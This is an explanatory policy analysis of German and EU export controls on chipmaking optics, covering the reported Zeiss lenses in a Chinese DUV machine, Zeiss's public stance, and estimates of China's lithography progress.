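German chip suppliers had their own commercial reasons to resist US controls. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann et al., 2024) examines Siemens, which sells chip-design software, Merck, which makes chip chemicals, and SÜSS MicroTec, which makes production equipment. Such companies depend on both American technology and Chinese customers, so they have a lot to lose if they must choose between them. The study did not cover Zeiss, which is only partly comparable. When a Chinese order for a lithography machine falls through, ASML loses the sale and Zeiss loses a component order from ASML. Zeiss's mask-tool business is more like the businesses in the study.

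A final objection is that national lists fragment the EU's single market. If Germany required a licence for something that a Belgian or French company could export freely, German companies would lose business and China would still get the product. This argument is good in general but weak for high-end lithography optics, since no other company in the EU makes comparable ones. It is stronger for inspection equipment, which several European companies make.

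### The Zeiss lenses in a Chinese machine

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that a lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that co-developed China's first advanced DUV machine, contained Zeiss projection lenses, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The chipmaker SMIC is testing the machine, and Huawei is testing it on its own production lines. They are using it on less complex chips for now, but the eventual target is advanced AI chips.

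Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources said that such lenses might be available on China's secondary market, where factories and dealers trade used equipment. Both statements can be true, because a lens that Zeiss sold to ASML years ago could have gone to China inside a machine that ASML sold legally, and someone could have removed it later.

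The evidence is thin, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, notes that the report relies on people familiar with the matter and that her own outlet had not verified it. The lenses could have come through the secondary market, but no published account traces a particular lens from Oberkochen to Shanghai. It is also unclear whether Yuliangsheng has used complete projection systems or reworked parts from several.

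If the report is right, the Chinese machine may be able to compete only because of its imported lens, which would make it a poor measure of what Chinese suppliers can make themselves. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* says SMIC is reportedly testing a 28-nanometre model and exposing wafers several times to make 7-nanometre-class chips. It also cites an estimate from the bank UBS that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was around 2004.

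A German licence rule would affect some of the possible routes and not others:

| How a Zeiss immersion lens could reach a Chinese toolmaker | Could a German licence rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Zeiss exports it directly from Germany | Yes, but Zeiss says it doesn't sell lithography optics this way |
| ASML forwards it from Veldhoven as a spare part | Possibly, if Zeiss knows the destination when the lens leaves Germany; otherwise it depends on EU and Dutch rules |
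| A dealer exports a used lens or machine from Germany | Yes, because the controls treat used goods like new ones |
| A dealer exports it from a country outside the EU | No, that country's own export rules apply |
| A Chinese factory resells equipment it already owns | No, unless the buyer accepted resale conditions, and those would be hard to enforce |

The newspaper's sources pointed to the last route, which is also the hardest for any European government to block. A German rule adopted today would not affect lenses already in China, and even one adopted ten years ago would not have helped if the lenses left Europe inside Dutch machines, because BAFA would never have received an application for them.

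Licences also do little to stop people from taking their knowledge elsewhere. Zafar's *Huawei Targets Chip Equipment Supplier Employees With 3x Salaries* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese efforts to recruit Zeiss staff had grown intense enough to involve Germany's domestic intelligence service. An engineer's decision to take a job in China is much harder to regulate than the export of a controlled drawing, which needs a licence, and experience in polishing and aligning lenses may be worth more to a Chinese competitor than any single document.

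Second-hand lenses can't support Chinese production indefinitely, though, because every machine needs a set of projection optics and Chinese chipmakers have good reason to keep their ASML machines running instead of selling them for parts. Yuliangsheng is due to make 12 machines by the end of 2026. TrendForce also cites a July Reuters report that gave a target for Aishengna, a state-owned company, of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and shares an address with it, according to the version of the report on Euronext. A few dozen used lenses might be obtainable, but hundreds would be much harder to find.

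Huawei seems to expect the same problem. Its investment arm Habo and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes ultra-precise optics and split off from the Chinese crystal maker Castech in 2022. Until a company like that can match Zeiss, a steady supply of spare immersion optics from Europe would be valuable to Chinese toolmakers, so controlling new shipments is worthwhile even though some lenses have already got through.

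Tighter controls also give Chinese chipmakers more reason to help domestic suppliers. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, argues in the Techzine article that restrictions push Chinese factories to work more closely with local toolmakers, whose machines then improve through use. He was describing restrictions in general, but a German rule limited to spare optics would add little to the pressure that existing bans on complete machines already create.

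Germany has a reasonable case for requiring export licences for immersion optics based on the optics' own specifications, mainly because the rule would cost little and would remove an arbitrary distinction between similar lenses. The rule would be better on the EU list than on a German one, because Berlin would attract less retaliation if 27 countries adopted it together, and because it would also cover used lenses leaving from any other member state. Mask tools for DUV are a harder decision, because a licence requirement would put real sales at risk and Germany would need evidence that Chinese chipmakers could not buy similar tools elsewhere.

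## What does Zeiss say about the controls, and does the evidence bear it out?

Zeiss opposes extending export controls to older DUV machines. Frank Rohmund, who runs its semiconductor business, says extending them would only make China innovate faster. He also thinks 15 years is a reasonable estimate of how long China will need to build its own EUV machine. Reports on China's EUV work fit that estimate fairly well. The claim that controls speed up China's innovation is much harder to test, because China was trying to build both kinds of machine before the controls began.

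### What Zeiss has said

Frank Rohmund is president and CEO of Carl Zeiss SMT GmbH and joined the Zeiss group's executive board in 2025, according to *Dr. Frank Rohmund*, a profile on Zeiss's website. Some headlines call him the CEO of Zeiss, but Andreas Pecher is CEO of the whole group. Rohmund used to head the EUV business, so he knows the optics well.

In July 2026 the Taiwanese technology outlet DigiTimes published Zeiss's views on whether China can catch up without EUV. The article, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026), reports that advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely in one unit, can improve performance but cannot fully replace EUV. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026), which relays that article, reports that Rohmund expects China's commercial production to stay at the 7-nanometre generation.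 Chinese factories could make 5-nanometre-class chips by exposing each layer several times, but fewer of those chips would work and each would cost more, so Rohmund thinks the approach is viable only with large state subsidies.

Rohmund made his remarks about 15 years in early September, in a Bloomberg TV interview at the Semicon Taiwan trade fair. Kwon's account suggests he was responding to a forecast rather than presenting his own calculation, and he added that China's progress is hard to measure. He said he saw no positive effect in wider DUV controls. They would also be bad for business, according to *德國蔡司：中國在頂尖晶片製造設備領域落後15年* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. News of Chinese immersion machines did not surprise him, since China had worked on the technology for decades, and he wanted to see what the machines could do.

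Zeiss then criticised the US plans more directly as EU ministers debated the MATCH Act. According to Xinhua's summary of 2 December, which names no speaker, the company warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt global chip supply chains.

Zeiss has become more outspoken since April 2024, when it gave no opinion on the American request. *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (Köhler, 2026), an article in a newspaper near Oberkochen, describes the September estimates as the first figures Rohmund and analysts had given for China's lag. Zeiss's 2024 answer was too guarded to show whether its opinion has changed or only its willingness to state it.

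Zeiss has an obvious commercial interest, because it loses orders when ASML loses Chinese sales and it sells mask tools to chipmakers itself. It has also opened a training centre in Shanghai, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ZEISS SMT expands capacity for the future of the semiconductor industry*. But a Chinese company that learned to make these optics would compete directly with Zeiss, so Zeiss's worry that the controls will encourage one may well be sincere.

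Zeiss didn't say in any of these reported remarks whether it wants Germany to license its optics, or whether it supports the existing controls on EUV. It also didn't say how much of its revenue depends on China, so the burden it warns about is hard to judge.

### How far China is from an EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Köhler writes that the engineers apparently used parts from older machines and included former ASML employees. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government is aiming for working chips by 2028, though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

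The optics were the prototype's main weakness, according to Reuters. The team had struggled to obtain systems like those Zeiss makes. A state optics institute in Changchun had helped get EUV light through the prototype's optical system, which still needed significant refinement.

Producing the light is only part of the problem because every mirror absorbs some of it. A very good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so after ten mirrors only about 3% is left. If each mirror reflected 60%, only 0.6% would be left, and each exposure would take nearly five times as long. Errors in a mirror's shape also distort the image, which a brighter source can't correct.

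ASML's history gives the 15-year estimate some support. The company told Reuters that it had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology came in 2019. According to 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026), a user-submitted article on a Chinese news portal, the bank UBS puts Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004 and counts about 15 years from that point to ASML's large-scale EUV production. The same interval from 2026 would end in 2041. UBS's forecast for China is less precise, at ten years or more, 自由時報 reports.

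China could be quicker than ASML because it already knows the design works and can hire people who have built it. It could also be slower, because ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and light-source technology from the United States, while China has to develop substitutes for both.

ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet has given similar figures. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 he put China a decade behind the United States in chip technology. He told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the lack of EUV left Chinese companies 10 to 15 years behind, according to PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities*. But Fouquet was comparing chips, whereas Rohmund was asked about building a machine. ASML also shares Zeiss's commercial interest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

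The US Commerce Department alleges a leak, which ASML denies according to Elektronikpraxis' *ASML-Fertigungsmaschinerie sol nach China gelagt sein* (2026). If it happened, the leak could shorten the wait, but Chinese engineers with a Zeiss mirror to study would still have to learn how to polish and measure one to the same accuracy.

Ten to fifteen years is therefore a reasonable range for a machine that factories could use the way they use ASML's. A crude machine that prints some chips for the state at great expense could come much sooner.

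### China's immersion DUV machines

China is much closer to having its own immersion DUV machines. Aishengna has begun producing them, according to a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or roughly $1 billion. It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's older lithography company.

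Its targets for 2026 and 2027 total about 25 machines, whereas Chinese buyers probably received about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone. The 2024 estimate comes from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. They based it on ASML's worldwide shipments of 129 immersion machines and a Chinese share of 70%.

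Reuters' source said the first Chinese machines also need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. A chip factory needs a machine that places patterns accurately and runs almost without a break. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, considers it very difficult to build immersion machines that can do this commercially for a whole year. Senior figures from SMIC and other Chinese chip companies have called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to 3DTested's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. Rohmund's remark that the West is still far ahead looks right for now.

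### Do the controls hold China back?

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that controls have kept China's output of advanced chips low, which they put at only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which has to use DUV, costs an estimated 40–50% more than the equivalent from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and as few as 20% of the chips work.

These figures support what Rohmund said in July about China's commercial prospects. They also suggest that the EUV controls are working, a point his criticism of wider DUV controls doesn't address. But commercial viability matters less if the Chinese state will pay. Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies, the processor pieces of its AI chips, in 2026, and Fedasiuk and Torres think China's existing DUV machines can almost certainly print them.

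Their arithmetic suggests that China has plenty of immersion machines for Huawei's target. One machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or up to 2.4 million a year if it never stops, so 90 machines could make about 216 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, some of which must be repeated on DUV machines. Even if the immersion machines did every step, they could process roughly two million wafers a year. Real factories would process far fewer, but the target would need only a small fraction of those two million.

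If this is right, a ban on new DUV sales would do little to reduce Chinese output at first, but would matter more as factories expanded or machines wore out. Ending maintenance, which Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need about every six months, would reduce output sooner.

### Do the controls speed China up?

The case for Rohmund's view is that a new Chinese machine has to compete with ASML's proven ones for as long as Chinese factories can buy them. A ban would remove that competition and give Aishengna customers willing to put up with early faults.

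In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) makes a similar argument in more detail, pointing out that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's but still can't get into advanced factories. The engineer argues that selling China some immersion machines keeps local competitors out, while withdrawing ASML's service would leave about 350 machines for Chinese engineers to take apart and learn from. The danger from a service ban seems real, but ASML's continued sales of older immersion machines to China did not prevent Aishengna, a state-backed competitor, from starting production.

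China planned to build its own immersion machines before the United States began tightening its controls in 2018. A government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic immersion DUV production before 2025 and EUV production before 2030, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The order of later events seems to favour Rohmund, since Aishengna appeared in 2023 and Chinese immersion production began in 2026, but that production started about a year and a half behind the roadmap. The delay doesn't prove that controls slowed China down, since governments often miss ambitious targets, but it doesn't suggest rapid acceleration either.

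To show that the controls caused the Chinese effort, one would need to know how fast it would have gone without them. Causation may also run both ways, because Chinese progress has prompted new controls. Fedasiuk and Torres, for example, want tighter DUV rules because SMIC has done so well with older machines.

Research spending by Chinese toolmakers doesn't settle the question either. CSIS found that research budgets at the eight largest listed companies grew very quickly after 2015, both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The later controls may have slowed growth by cutting these companies off from foreign parts and expertise. Chinese factories may also have delayed buying local machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. The figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, so they are weak evidence about lithography.

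CSIS calculated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. China has advanced much further in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no export controls. Bernstein's work suggests that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of export controls does.

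CSIS does find strong evidence that controls made China want its own equipment more. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC yet, but it feared they would come. Chinese companies have even more reason to fear controls now, and they would probably keep looking for local suppliers even if Congress dropped the MATCH Act.

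Rohmund's argument is therefore plausible for older DUV machines, where a Chinese substitute is close enough to benefit from a ban. It is weaker for EUV, because if China needs 15 years, controls could speed up its progress considerably and still leave it without a competitive machine for a decade.

### Would the burden fall mainly on Europe?

Zeiss is partly right that the MATCH Act's effects are uneven. The bill singles out immersion DUV machines, which no American company makes. AEI puts ASML's share of shipments of these machines at 90%. The House committee also removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool, and American companies are strong in etching. But American toolmakers have faced strict limits of their own since 2022.

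The warning about supply chains depends mostly on servicing. If ASML abruptly stopped deliveries or maintenance, the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC would produce less, and prices for devices and servers would rise, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The risk is greater under the Senate bill, which is stricter on servicing than the House version.
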